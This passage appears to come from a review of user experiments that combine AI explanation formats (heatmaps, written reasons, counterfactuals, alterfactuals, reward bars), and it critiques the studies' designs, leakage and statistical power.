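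Individual examples suggest how a written explanation and a heatmap could complement each other. When the question was whether a man was leaning forward, the written explanation was only that he was riding a wave, and the heatmap showed his posture better. When the question was whether it was cloudy, the written explanation that the sky was clear and blue was more informative than a few highlighted patches of sky. Park and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the point, so the examples do not show how often this happens.

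Participants saw the image, the question, the correct answer and the explanation, but not the system's answer, and judged whether the system had answered correctly. The system was right in half of the cases, so guessing would score about 50 percent.

| Explanation | Visual questions | Activities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| Sentence only | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| Full system, trained on image descriptions | 66.5% | 72.5% |
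| Full system, trained on reasons | 70.0% | 80.5% |

The full system raised accuracy on visual questions by 12.5 points, 8.5 more than the sentence alone. On activities, it raised accuracy by 29 points, 4 more than the sentence alone.

These last two figures probably overstate the combination gain. No group saw only the heatmap, and if the heatmap alone had done better than the sentence alone, the gain would be smaller. Removing the heatmap also changed the sentences, because the decoder no longer received the weighted image features. Human judges found the activity sentences at least as good as human-written ones in 38.2 percent of cases with the map and 21.4 percent without it, so some of the 4 points may come from better sentences.

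In *Do Language Models Help or Harm?* (Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues, 2026), participants identified dog breeds with the help of either a Grad-CAM heatmap or the same kind of heatmap plus a narrative from GPT-4o. Unlike the 2018 test, this study had a heatmap-only condition, but it had no narrative-only condition, so it also cannot show that the combination helps more than either explanation alone.

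Park and colleagues report neither the number of participants nor a significance test. All eight percentages are multiples of 0.5, as they would be with 200 judgements per condition. If there were 200, the margin of error is about 9 points for the 8.5-point difference and 8 points for the 4-point difference, so both differences could be due to chance.

Leakage is a more serious problem, because the system writes its sentence to justify the answer it gave. Suppose the picture shows a man mowing a lawn and the system classifies it as vacuuming. A participant who sees the correct activity, "mowing lawn", next to a sentence about a man with a vacuum cleaner can conclude that the system was wrong without knowing why it made the mistake. Park and colleagues had told the people who wrote the training sentences not to name the activity, but a description of the equipment reveals the activity almost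 as clearly.

The test also differs from real use, where people who already have the correct answer can compare it with the system's output and do not need an explanation to find the errors. The rise from 51.5 to 80.5 percent shows that the explanations carried a lot of information about the system's answers, but not that participants could have predicted the answer for a new picture.

### Four explanations together

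Hase and Bansal prevented this kind of leakage by testing people on different inputs from the ones explained. They also tested a broader mixture of explanations, giving a feature attribution, a rule, an example and a counterfactual for each output. They used two neural networks. One classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative and was right about 81 percent of the time. The other predicted from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year and was right about 83 percent of the time.

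The mixture, which they call the composite, combined four methods:

- LIME approximates the network near one input with a simple sum. For one review, it started from a baseline of 0.54, subtracted 0.18 for "cynical", added 0.10 for "best", and made three smaller or similar adjustments. The total was 0.41, on the negative side of 0.5.
- Anchor looks for a condition under which the output almost always stays the same, such as the presence of the word "bittersweet".
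- The prototype method scores each class by how close the input is to the nearest prototype of that class. The score is maxₖ exp(−‖g(x) − pₖ‖²), where g(x) is the network's internal code for the input and pₖ is the code of a prototype for that class. Participants saw the closest prototype and the features that mattered most for the match.
- The decision-boundary method finds a slightly edited input with the opposite output and lists the edits in steps. It is a counterfactual explanation, and the composite showed only its final step.

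The participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Hase and Bansal randomly assigned them to one method and one kind of data. Once each of the ten combinations had at least three complete tests, they assigned the remaining students to the composite. Ten students took part twice, and the experiment had 39 tests after three exclusions.

Half of the experiment used forward simulation, with the before-and-after procedure described earlier. The other half used counterfactual simulation on up to 32 inputs. Students predicted first without explanations, then again while seeing explanations of the original outputs. Half of the edits to the inputs changed the output.

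The table shows how many percentage points students' accuracy changed after they received explanations, with 95 percent margins of error. The text and tabular columns each include both kinds of test, and the forward and counterfactual columns group the same responses by kind of test.

| Explanation | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
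| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

The composite did not produce a significant improvement in any column. Compared with the best single method in each column, it scored 0.1 points higher for text, but 10.9 points lower for tabular data, 7.8 lower for forward simulation and 2.2 lower for counterfactual simulation. The tabular result is the most striking, because the composite included a LIME explanation, and LIME alone had raised accuracy by 11.3 points. Taken at face value, the other three explanations cancelled almost all of that benefit.

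The data are too imprecise to support that reading. If the groups are treated as independent, the 10.9-point loss on tabular data has a margin of error of about 13.6 points. The results for counterfactual simulation do not show that prototypes worked better than the composite, even though only prototypes had a significant effect (p = .03, compared with p = .12 for the composite). The two differ by 2.2 points, with a margin of error of about 12.7. Narrowing that margin to 2 points would take around forty times as many participants.

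Two of the table's twenty comparisons were significant, LIME on tabular data and prototypes in counterfactual simulation. Both results need caution, because about one comparison would reach the 5 percent threshold by chance even if no explanation had any effect. Hase and Bansal also urge caution because the intervals are wide.

The study also had no group that repeated the test without explanations, so students might have improved just from seeing the same examples and answering the same questions again. Many of the changes were near zero, which suggests that any practice effect was small. It would also have affected all the methods, so it matters less for comparing the composite with its parts.

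An experiment can get more precise results from the same number of people if everyone works under every condition. Goedhart, Birbil and Faisal (2026) use this design to compare how well people understand a model with no explanation, with feature importance scores, and with counterfactuals that give either single values or intervals. Each participant is compared with themselves, which removes differences in ability between groups. A researcher could add a combined condition, but people who have studied one explanation of a model may carry what they learned into the next condition. Varying the order of the conditions, or using a new model for each, would reduce this problem.

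### What may have limited the composite

In the forward test, students read explanations of 16 cases and then had to put them away before making predictions. Some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned, and the composite gave them about four times as many explanations to remember. In the counterfactual test, the explanations stayed in view, and the composite's estimated effect was 7.4 points, compared with −2.1 in the forward test. Prototypes showed the same pattern, and Hase and Bansal suggest that they may help only when people can see them beside the input. The intervals overlap, but the pattern fits cognitive load theory, which predicts that extra material does more harm when people have to remember it.

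Adding explanations also helps little if none of them covers the relevant feature. The network classified the excerpt "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but classified the edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. After seeing explanations, students got only 7 of 13 predictions right, and no method improved on its earlier result.

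Each method failed for a different reason. Anchor's rule depended on the word "bittersweet", which the edit had removed, so the rule no longer applied. The words LIME listed had weights smaller than 0.04, against a baseline of 0.91, which implied that changing a few words would make no difference. The decision-boundary method showed that changing three words could reverse the output, but it replaced them with different words from those used in the test item. The prototype method showed another positive review and marked none of its words as important.

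A student with all four explanations would have seen a conflict between LIME, which suggested that the output was stable, and the counterfactual, which showed that a small edit could overturn it. A careful student might have suspected that LIME's explanation was incomplete. But the conflict was not flagged in the composite, and the student still had to work out whether "teary" and "devoid" would affect the output in the same way as the words in the counterfactual.

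*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) proposes a more deliberate way of choosing which explanations to combine. A designer starts with one explanation, identifies what users might wrongly infer from it, and adds another that corrects the mistake. The two should be coherent and not repeat each other. For the film review, the designer could pair LIME with the counterfactual and add a sentence saying that the small weights do not rule out a change in output. The student would then read two explanations instead of four and would know why the second was included.

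The composite and the prototype-only condition also used prototypes differently. The students who saw only prototypes received explanations from a network that classified inputs by comparing them with prototypes. For the composite, Hase and Bansal fitted prototypes to the fixed internal features of the network that the other methods explained, so these prototypes had no part in computing its output. A lower score for the composite could therefore reflect less informative prototypes as well as the burden of reading more.

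### The same content as a chart or a list

Delaunay (2024), in *Explainability for Machine Learning Models*, presented the same content in different forms, whereas the composite combined explanations with different content. The experiment used two small neural networks. One sorted people into four weight categories and was right 78 percent of the time, and the other sorted defendants into four levels of risk of reoffending and was right 67 percent of the time. Participants received a feature attribution, a rule or a counterfactual, as either a bar chart or a bulleted list, except in the control groups, which received no explanation. Delaunay recruited 280 people online, 20 in each of the 14 groups.

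For each of four cases, participants made their own prediction, saw the network's output with its explanation, and then selected the features they thought the network had used. Delaunay scored these selections by precision, the share of the selected features that appeared in the explanation, and recall, the share of the explanation's features that the participant selected. For example, someone who picks three features, including only one of the two in the explanation, has a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1/2.

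The choice between chart and list had no significant effect on precision in either task. The kind of explanation mattered much more. In the obesity task, the rule groups reached a median precision of 0.9, while the counterfactual groups reached about 0.3, no better than people without an explanation. In the same task, lists led to higher recall for feature attributions and rules, and charts led to higher recall for counterfactuals. The reoffending task did not show this pattern.

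These scores measure something simpler than forward simulation, because the explanation was the answer key. A participant could get full marks by copying the listed features, even if the explanation was unfaithful to the network. The low scores still show that many people either did not take in the list or did not accept it as complete.

The scoring also put counterfactuals at a disadvantage. In one of Delaunay's examples, the feature attribution includes five features and the counterfactual only two. A participant who sees the counterfactual and selects five features can score at most 0.4 for precision. Selecting more than two is reasonable, because a counterfactual does not imply that the features it leaves out are irrelevant. Delaunay acknowledges this and suggests that questions about what would happen if an input changed would suit counterfactuals better.

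No participant saw both the chart and the list, so the experiment cannot show whether adding text to a chart helps. Recall depended on both the kind of explanation and its form, which suggests that developers should not assume text will be the stronger part of a combined explanation whatever the explanation contains. With 20 people per group, even this needs another test.

One participant complained that they did not understand "why the AI kept selecting different criteria to assess each individual." Each explanation covered a single person, so presenting it as both a chart and a list would not have answered this complaint. A general account of how the network behaves across people might have answered it.

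### Explanations in sequence

People can also receive explanations one at a time and stop when they have seen enough. In *INTERROLANG*, Feldhus, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a chat tool that explains language classifiers this way. One classifier answered yes-or-no questions about a passage, another detected offensive tweets, and a third labelled the purpose of an utterance in a conversation, such as asking a question or making a request.

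In the prediction test, raters saw an input without the classifier's output. The tool showed them explanations one at a time in random order, and after each one they could predict the output or see the next explanation. After predicting, they marked which explanations had helped. Six raters each saw nine inputs. Four had co-written the paper, and the other two were students who worked at the same institute and had already tried the tool.

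| Explanation seen | Correct predictions | Rated helpful | Correct when rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reason | 94.7% | 68.4% | 100% |
| Important words | 91.4% | 82.9% | 93.1% |
| Important sentences | 90.0% | 60.0% | 94.4% |
| Similar cases | 88.5% | 61.5% | 87.5% |
| Counterfactual | 85.0% | 25.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial example | 84.0% | 56.0% | 85.7% |

An adversarial example in this tool is a small edit that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. The accuracies in the table show how often raters were right when a given format was among the explanations they had seen. Raters went through about four steps on average before predicting, so these accuracies do not measure what each format achieves alone.

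Feldhus and colleagues conclude that people need combinations, since one explanation was rarely enough. They suggest that important words and written reasons help people form an idea of what the classifier does, which they can then check with counterfactuals and adversarial examples. These roles are sensible, but the test does not establish them, because no group was limited to one explanation and no group predicted without any. Raters could easily keep asking for more, so the average of four explanations does not show how many they needed. They may also have asked for more when an input was difficult, in which case the number would reflect that difficulty.

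Leakage may also partly explain the high accuracy. The raters were tested on the same inputs that the explanations described. The tool produced each written reason by giving a language model the input and the classifier's output and asking for an explanation, so the reason could easily reveal the output. A sample answer about important words includes the label, with certain insults described as mattering most "for the hate speech label".

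The counterfactual results reflect the quality of the edits more than the format, because the program that generated the edits often failed to find one that changed the output. The percentages are also consistent with only 20 uses of a counterfactual, of which raters marked 5 as helpful. They predicted correctly in 4 of those 5, so one different prediction would have changed the accuracy from 80 percent to 60 or 100 percent.

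### Ratings compared with predictions

To test whether people can judge which explanations help them, Hase and Bansal asked students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". The composite scored 4.5 for text and 5.1 for tabular data, and only LIME scored higher, with 4.8 and 5.4. However, the composite had no clear effect on the students' accuracy.

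Ratings of individual explanations did not predict students' accuracy either. In the counterfactual test, students rated an explanation and then predicted the output for the edited input. When the rating rose from 4 to 5, the estimated change in accuracy was between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points on text, and between −2.6 and +5.3 on tabular data. Both intervals include zero, but they also include a useful positive relationship, and Hase and Bansal stress that they have not ruled out a relationship.

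Delaunay likewise found no correlation between how well participants thought they understood the network and their precision and recall, though these scores have the weaknesses described above. At the end of that study, participants described what was good and bad about the explanation. Some people in the control group did not seem to notice that they had never received one, including one who wrote that "it was easy to read".

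## Experiments that add counterfactuals or comparison cases

Counterfactuals and other contrasting cases can show how an input would have to differ for the output to change, which heatmaps and typical examples do not. Hase and Bansal's composite included a counterfactual, but their design could not separate its effect from those of the other three explanations. Such effects are easier to separate in experiments that combine fewer explanations.

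### Counterfactual X-rays compared with heatmaps

Mertes and colleagues tested the edited X-rays from their generator on 118 people, only eight of whom reported experience in health care. The classifier was right on 91.7 percent of its test images. Each participant saw either the edited X-rays, heatmaps from LIME, or heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). In this study, LIME marked the five most important patches of the image. LRP works backwards from the classifier's output and gives each pixel a share of it. Participants then predicted the classifier's output for 12 X-rays, half of which it had misclassified.

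Participants who saw counterfactuals predicted the classifier's output much better, by 1.47 standard deviations compared with LRP and 1.55 compared with LIME. Mertes and colleagues attribute this to the disease, whose haze appears in the same parts of the lung that look clear in a healthy person. A heatmap therefore marks similar regions whichever diagnosis the classifier gives, whereas the counterfactual edit changes the haze itself.

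However, participants could see the explanation while predicting the classifier's output, and the edited X-ray reveals that output. If moving a slider from the original to the edited X-ray clears the lung, the classifier's output must have been pneumonia. Heatmaps reveal less about the output, which may account for part of the large difference.

Participants also described what they thought the AI paid attention to, and the counterfactual group scored 0.85 standard deviations higher than the LRP group and 0.66 higher than the LIME group. Annotators gave points for mentioning opacity, the feature that defines the pneumonia class in the data, but none for answers that named only organs or regions. Some people who had seen heatmaps wrote that the AI looked at the abdomen or the armpits, which could be correct if the classifier used those areas. The study had no group with both a heatmap and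 a counterfactual, so it supports including counterfactuals in a combined explanation but doesn't show whether the combination works better than either one alone.

### Adding a comparison clip and words

*Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process* (Zhang and Lim, 2021) combined a heatmap with contrasting cases and short verbal descriptions. Its network, RexNet, classifies the emotion in three-second recordings of actors speaking a fixed sentence with one of eight emotions. It was correct on 78.5 percent of the test clips.

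The heatmap is a coloured bar under the spoken words, and it compares two emotions. Let sʸ be the map of what mattered for the emotion y that the network reported, and sᵞ the map for an alternative emotion γ. The heatmap is then

ςʸᵞ = (1 − sᵞ) ⊙ sʸ

where ⊙ means multiplying the two maps point by point. For example, suppose one moment has an importance of 0.8 for anger and 0.9 for fear. Its value in the comparison is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. A moment with 0.6 for anger and 0.1 for fear gets 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The bar therefore highlights the second moment, which separates anger from fear, even though the first mattered more for anger.

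For the contrasting case, Zhang and Lim built a generator that turns a recording into the same sentence spoken with another emotion. A classifier recognised the intended emotion in only 30.7 percent of the generated clips, compared with 12.5 percent by chance, so they instead used real recordings of the same actor speaking the same words with a different emotion in the experiments. These clips are comparison cases, not strict counterfactuals, because two real recordings may differ in ways unrelated to the output.

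The verbal cues rate the clip's shrillness, loudness, average pitch, pitch range, speed and pauses as higher than, lower than or similar to those of the contrasting emotion. Calm speech, for instance, is similar to happy speech in its pauses but lower on the other five. RexNet's cues were right 71.9 percent of the time.

Zhang and Lim first asked 14 people to think aloud while using these explanations. One participant mistakenly thought the coloured bar showed rises and falls in tone. Many found the clips intuitive, but one found the cues too abstract to compare.

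The main experiment had 175 participants recruited online, but 14 were excluded because they had never played a clip. Participants were randomly assigned to five groups. Everyone practised on eight clips and saw the correct answers, then named the emotion in 16 more clips without seeing the network's output. They could divide 100 points among several emotions, and their score was the number of points they put on the correct one. The table below compares each group with the group that received no explanation.

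| Explanation | Points on the correct emotion | Rated helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | No significant improvement | Higher (p = .0443) |
| Comparison clips | Higher (p = .0160) | Higher |
| Clips and verbal cues | Higher (p = .0007) | Higher |
| Heatmap, clips and verbal cues | No significant improvement | Higher |

Zhang and Lim made many comparisons, so they counted a result as significant only if p was below .005. Only the clips with verbal cues met this threshold for accuracy. They conclude that verbal cues make the clips more useful and that adding the heatmap cancels the benefit.

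Both conclusions go somewhat beyond what these comparisons show. A p-value of .0007 corresponds to a difference of about 3.4 standard errors, and .0160 to about 2.4. If the groups were of similar size, the clips with cues therefore beat the clips alone by only about one standard error, which could easily be chance. The group with all three parts did not differ significantly from the group with none, but showing that it did worse than the group with clips and cues would require comparing those two groups directly.

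The experiment tested five of the eight possible combinations of heatmap, clips and verbal cues, counting no explanation as one. No group saw the cues alone, the heatmap with only the clips, or the heatmap with only the cues. The cues alone might have worked as well as the cues with the clips, in which case combining them would have added nothing.

A more basic difficulty is that Zhang and Lim selected only cases in which the network was right and its explanations were coherent, so the correct emotion always matched the network's output. Someone good at recognising emotions by ear could score well while ignoring the network, which is why Hase and Bansal wanted the model to be wrong in half of the test cases. The clips also help people recognise emotions directly. One participant narrowed down the possible emotions, listened to their clips and chose the closest match. This strategy would work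 equally well with labelled recordings and no AI. The gain from clips and cues is real evidence that they help people name emotions, but weak evidence that they help people understand RexNet.

The full combination may not have helped because participants did not use its parts together. In their comments, people with all three parts praised the heatmap, the clips or the cues, but nobody described using several of them together, and one was unsure how to apply the information. Time does not seem to have been the problem, since they took 26.1 seconds per clip, not significantly longer than the 21.0 seconds taken without an explanation. Zhang and Lim suggest attaching separate cues to each highlighted moment, which should also reduce split attention.

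### Showing what does not matter

A counterfactual draws attention to features that matter, but people often want to know which ones do not. Suppose a bank's AI rejects a loan application, and the counterfactual shows that a higher income would have led to approval. This does not rule out that the applicant's skin colour also affected the output. Mertes, Karle and colleagues (2022), in *Alterfactual Explanations*, proposed to fill this gap with a changed case that has the same output. An alterfactual explanation changes the irrelevant features as much as possible and leaves the relevant ones alone. Formally, it is an input a that lies as far as possible from the original x, under two conditions:

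f(a) = f(x) and d(a, B) = d(x, B)

B is the decision boundary, where the output switches from one class to the other, and d is distance. The second condition requires that the change does not move the input closer to a different output.

The first experiment used an invented AI that applied three rules to detect forged documents. It labelled every document of up to 50 words as forged. It labelled documents of 51 to 150 words as forged only if the parchment was light or medium in colour. It labelled all other documents as authentic. The year of creation had no effect. The table shows one of the documents with both explanations.

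| | Document | Alterfactual | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | 40 | 40 | 51 |
| Parchment | Dark | Light | Dark |
| Year | 150 BC | 200 AD | 150 BC |
| Output | Forged | Forged | Authentic |

The 113 participants saw a counterfactual explanation, an alterfactual explanation, both, or neither. They predicted the AI's output for eight documents and then rated how relevant each feature was. Predictions did not differ significantly between the groups, but the relevance ratings did. The alterfactual group did best on the ratings, scoring 0.89 standard deviations above the counterfactual group and 1.24 above the combined group. The combined group also scored below the group that saw no explanation.

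Mertes and colleagues suspect that two explanations overloaded people, but the table may also have confused them because an unchanged value means something different in each column. In the alterfactual column, it means that the feature matters, while in the counterfactual column it means only that the feature did not need to change. A clearer layout might remove this difficulty.

The result is also much less certain than the effect sizes suggest. Participants could reveal each explanation with a button, and Mertes and colleagues moved everyone who never used it into the group without explanations. This undid part of the random assignment, because the people who stayed in the explanation groups may have been more diligent. It also left the groups small. For two groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the test statistic t and the effect size d are related by

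t = d √(n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂))

The published values imply that about 15 people remained in the alterfactual group, 19 in the counterfactual group and 11 in the combined group. The observed difference between the alterfactual and combined groups was 1.24, but with only 15 and 11 people, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.1.

The second experiment used a real classifier. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant Irrelevance*, trained a small network to tell ankle boots from sneakers in greyscale pictures, which it did with 96.7 percent accuracy. They also trained a generator to produce counterfactuals, which add or remove the shaft of a boot, and alterfactuals, which change features such as the colour of the shoe or the width of the shaft.

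This time, 131 young adults recruited at a university took part in four groups of 32 or 33, which are all the groups needed to test for a combination gain. They predicted the network's output for eight pictures, half of which it had misclassified. The figures below are in standard deviations and come from the effect sizes reported for the two experiments. The first three columns of numbers compare each group with the group that received no explanation.

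| Experiment and measure | Counterfactual | Alterfactual | Both | Combination gain | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgeries, relevance of features | −0.07 | +0.82 | −0.42 | −1.24 | −1.17 |
| Shoes, predictions | +0.28 | +0.79 | +0.97 | +0.18 | −0.10 |

In the shoe experiment, the two explanations together were significantly better than the counterfactual alone, by 0.69 standard deviations. They were only 0.18 standard deviations better than the alterfactual alone, which was the better single explanation, and the margin of error on that gain was about 0.49 either way. Detecting a true gain of 0.18 with 80 percent probability would take roughly 485 people per group. A study without the alterfactual group would have reported the 0.69 as the benefit of combining.

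The two experiments also differed in what alterfactuals improved. With the forgeries, they improved people's understanding of the features but not their predictions, and with the shoes it was the other way round. Mertes and colleagues point out that people already know how boots differ from sneakers. Even participants without explanations identified the relevant features of the shoes well, which left less room for improvement.

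Leakage could also explain this result, because participants again saw the explanation while predicting. The generator is trained to produce alterfactuals that look like ordinary members of the class the network chose. If the network mistakes a sneaker for a boot, the alterfactual should tend to look like a boot, and participants can tell the network's answer from the picture. A counterfactual contains the same information, but participants have to remember to reverse it. This could explain why counterfactuals alone produced no significant improvement over no explanation (p = .258). Testing participants on new shoes without explanations would show whether they had learned anything general about the network.

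Both parts of this combination are altered versions of the same input, so the experiment tests whether two contrasting cases help more than one. A developer can't use it to decide whether to add a counterfactual to a heatmap or a sentence.

### How a counterfactual can mislead

A correct counterfactual can still leave people with a wrong idea of the system. This is easy to see with the forgery detector because its rules are known.

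Suppose the AI labels a 100-word document on light parchment as forged. One counterfactual changes the parchment to dark, and another raises the word count to 151. Both are correct, but someone who sees only the first may conclude that the AI judges documents by their colour.

Now suppose the document has 40 words on light parchment. The AI would classify it as authentic if it had 51 words on dark parchment. Because this changes two features at once, the user may think that dark parchment alone would have been enough, although the AI rejects every document this short. The AI would also accept the document if it stayed on light parchment but had 151 words. Which change is smaller depends on how the designer weighs a change of colour against a hundred extra words, so the explanation reflects the designer's measure of distance as well as the AI.

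Counterfactual images add further problems. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of explainable AI in medical imaging, notes that realistic and clinically relevant counterfactuals are hard to produce. If an edited X-ray contains an unnatural smudge, a viewer cannot know whether the classifier responded to the medical change or to the smudge. The change in a realistic image may still be exaggerated. Mertes and colleagues trained their X-ray generator to make the classifier as certain as possible of the opposite diagnosis, so that people without medical training would notice the change. They warn that experts might find such edits overdone. A user who sees a lung full of haze also learns little about how much haze is enough for the classifier to report pneumonia.

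Some edits fail to change the classifier's output. This happened with about 5 percent of the edited X-rays overall, and about 13 percent of those labelled as showing opacity. The shoe generator failed in about 12 percent of cases. A developer can detect these failures by running the classifier on the edited image before anyone sees it. Mertes and colleagues used only explanations that had passed this check in the shoe experiment, so the experiment did not test how people respond to faulty ones.

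Methods for generating counterfactuals have changed since these studies. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) compares a new method with the X-ray generator of Mertes and colleagues and with MoPaDi, a diffusion model. The new method builds its edits from a collection of regions that explain earlier positive classifications. The paper also tests a naive version, which copies the explaining region from the closest positive image into the original. More convincing images would remove one source of misunderstanding, but even a perfectly realistic edit shows only one way to change the output.

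These weaknesses may help explain why experiments with counterfactuals disagree. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) reviews the tests with users and finds mixed, sometimes inconclusive results. Other factors seem to matter more, including people's expertise, whether the task asks for a prediction or a diagnosis, and whether the features are categories or quantities. The last factor plausibly matters in the forgery example, because "51 words instead of 40" leaves the user wondering whether 45 would have been enough, while "dark instead of light" raises no such question.

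### More than one contrast

One remedy is to show several counterfactuals for the same output. For the document with 40 words on light parchment, one could have 51 words on dark parchment and another 151 words on light parchment. Together they suggest that the required length depends on the parchment's colour, which neither shows alone. In a doctoral thesis, Bove (2023) tested this idea in laboratory studies that measured objective understanding and satisfaction separately. Showing several counterfactuals made explanations easier to understand, and tools for comparing them seemed promising for improving satisfaction.

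However, additional examples improve an explanation only if they change different features. Two counterfactuals that both change the word count, to 151 and to 160, would add reading time but almost no information.

Users can also help choose the contrast. In Zhang and Lim's experiment, participants could pick the emotions they were unsure about and hear the corresponding clips. This spares them unnecessary comparisons, but they may miss an alternative that hasn't occurred to them. Bove found that letting people explore an explanation improved their understanding of feature attributions too. Later interview studies describe systems that go further and let users edit the input.

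Contrasts can also come from real data, which avoids artificial-looking edits. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, tried this with 1,150 users of QuickDraw, an online platform where people make a drawing and a neural network guesses what it shows. The explanations were drawings from the network's training data. Normative explanations showed what the intended object normally looks like, while comparative ones let users compare their drawing with alternatives. As with retrieved X-rays, the drawback is that a real drawing differs from the user's in many ways at once.

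Neither Zhang and Lim nor Mertes and colleagues tested every combination of the four formats. Zhang and Lim came closest with their heatmap, comparison clips and verbal cues, but they left out three of the eight possible groups. Testing every combination of heatmaps, sentences, similar cases and counterfactuals would need sixteen groups. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a 286-person study of feature importance, counterfactuals, natural language and similar cases, with a no-explanation baseline. Such a study can identify the best single format.

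Five groups would be enough to test whether all four formats together beat the best single format: one for each format and one for the full combination. If the true gain were as small as the 0.18 standard deviations in the shoe experiment, this test would need about 2,400 people. A developer who wants to know which of the four formats could be left out would also need the other eleven groups.

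## Experiments with game-playing agents

The systems discussed so far give one output for one input, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent makes a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation it faces next. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe such an agent as one that learns behaviour by trial and error in a dynamic environment. An agent that plays Pacman, for example, moves through a maze, earns points for eating pills and dies if a ghost catches it. Over millions of moves, it learns a policy, which is a rule that selects an action in every situation.

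The agents in the experiments below choose actions by their Q-values. The Q-value of action a in situation s is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes a now and follows its policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

The terms r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

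A policy is harder to understand than a single classification because the reason for a move often depends on what happens later. When Pacman turns away from a pill, it may be escaping a ghost or heading for a larger reward. A heatmap can show that the ghost mattered, but the viewer still has to work out how it affected the agent's later moves. An agent also encounters far more situations than anyone could review, so whoever explains it has to choose which ones to show.

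### Reward bars and strategy summaries

Reward decomposition splits the expected reward into named parts. For a simulated car, the parts might be changing lanes, driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each part c and adds them up to choose an action:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

The user sees each part as a bar. Suppose the bars for moving right are 2 for changing lanes, 1 for speed and 6 for the right-hand lane, while the bars for accelerating are 1, 5 and 1. The totals, 9 and 7, show only that the agent prefers to move right, but the bars also show that it gives up some speed to be in the right-hand lane.

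The agent uses the numbers shown in reward bars to make its decision. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* that a heatmap usually comes from a separate analysis after training and may not accurately reflect how the agent decides. But reward bars require developers to name the parts of the reward and build them into the agent before training it. The bars also don't show which objects on the screen led the agent to expect a reward.

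A strategy summary is a small set of clips, or sometimes still images, of the agent's behaviour, so it works as an example-based explanation. A program called HIGHLIGHTS selects the moments at which the choice of action matters most. One version scores each situation by the gap between the two best actions:

I(s) = highest Q(s, a) − second-highest Q(s, a)

If two moves are almost equally good, the score is near zero and the program leaves the moment out. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, also skips moments that closely resemble ones it has already chosen. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an overview of explanations for agents, notes that summaries suit visual tasks but not agents that take other kinds of input, such as personal assistants.

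### Heatmaps with reward bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, compared reward bars, heatmaps, both and neither in a simple strategy game. At each decision point, the agent attacked one of the four quadrants of a map. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points if it or its allies were damaged. The 124 participants were Oregon State University students who were not computer science majors and had never taken an AI course.

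The students predicted the agent's attack at 14 decision points. After each prediction, they saw what the agent did, along with the explanation for their group. Because the explanation came after the prediction, it could not reveal the answer, and it could help only if students learned something from it that applied to later maps. At the end, they wrote a description of how the agent made decisions. Anderson and colleagues scored these descriptions with a rubric that gave 25 percent for each of four basic ideas, such as that the agent tries to maximise its score, with small additions and deductions for details.

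The published tests of the description scores imply the following differences, if the groups were about equal in size.

| Comparison | p | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Both formats, against neither | .005 | 0.74 |
| Reward bars, against no reward bars | .012 | 0.46 |
| Heatmaps, against no heatmaps | .086 | 0.31 |

The last two rows each compare half of the students with the other half, so the group that saw both formats is counted in each row. Anderson and colleagues conclude that people needed both formats for a significant improvement over no explanation. They report no test of both formats against reward bars alone, so this does not establish that the combination worked better than reward bars. In a design with four equal groups, the raw difference between both formats and neither always equals the sum of the two main effects, so the large figure in the first row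 is not evidence that the formats reinforced each other. If the effects added up, heatmaps would have improved on reward bars alone by about 0.31 standard deviations, which is smaller than the margin of error of about 0.5 for two groups of 31.

The descriptions suggest that students learned different things from the two formats. Of the 46 students who wrote that the agent maximised its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Eight students, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed that the agent wrongly predicted heavy penalties for harming allies even when it was attacking an enemy. This flaw also shows that reward bars can accurately show an agent's predictions even when those predictions are wrong. Heatmaps seemed to help people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death, since 10 of the 15 students who mentioned this had seen them. The evidence is weak, because a split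 at least this favourable to heatmaps would occur by chance about 15 percent of the time.

Better descriptions did not lead to reliably better predictions. Accuracy depended heavily on the map and did not improve over the session in any group. At four decision points, at least 75 percent of the students without explanations were right, which left little room for explanations to improve accuracy. At others, every group did worse than the 25 percent expected from guessing. At one of these, all the students who had only reward bars were wrong. Anderson and colleagues suggest that these students needed the heatmaps to see how much the agent's own health mattered.

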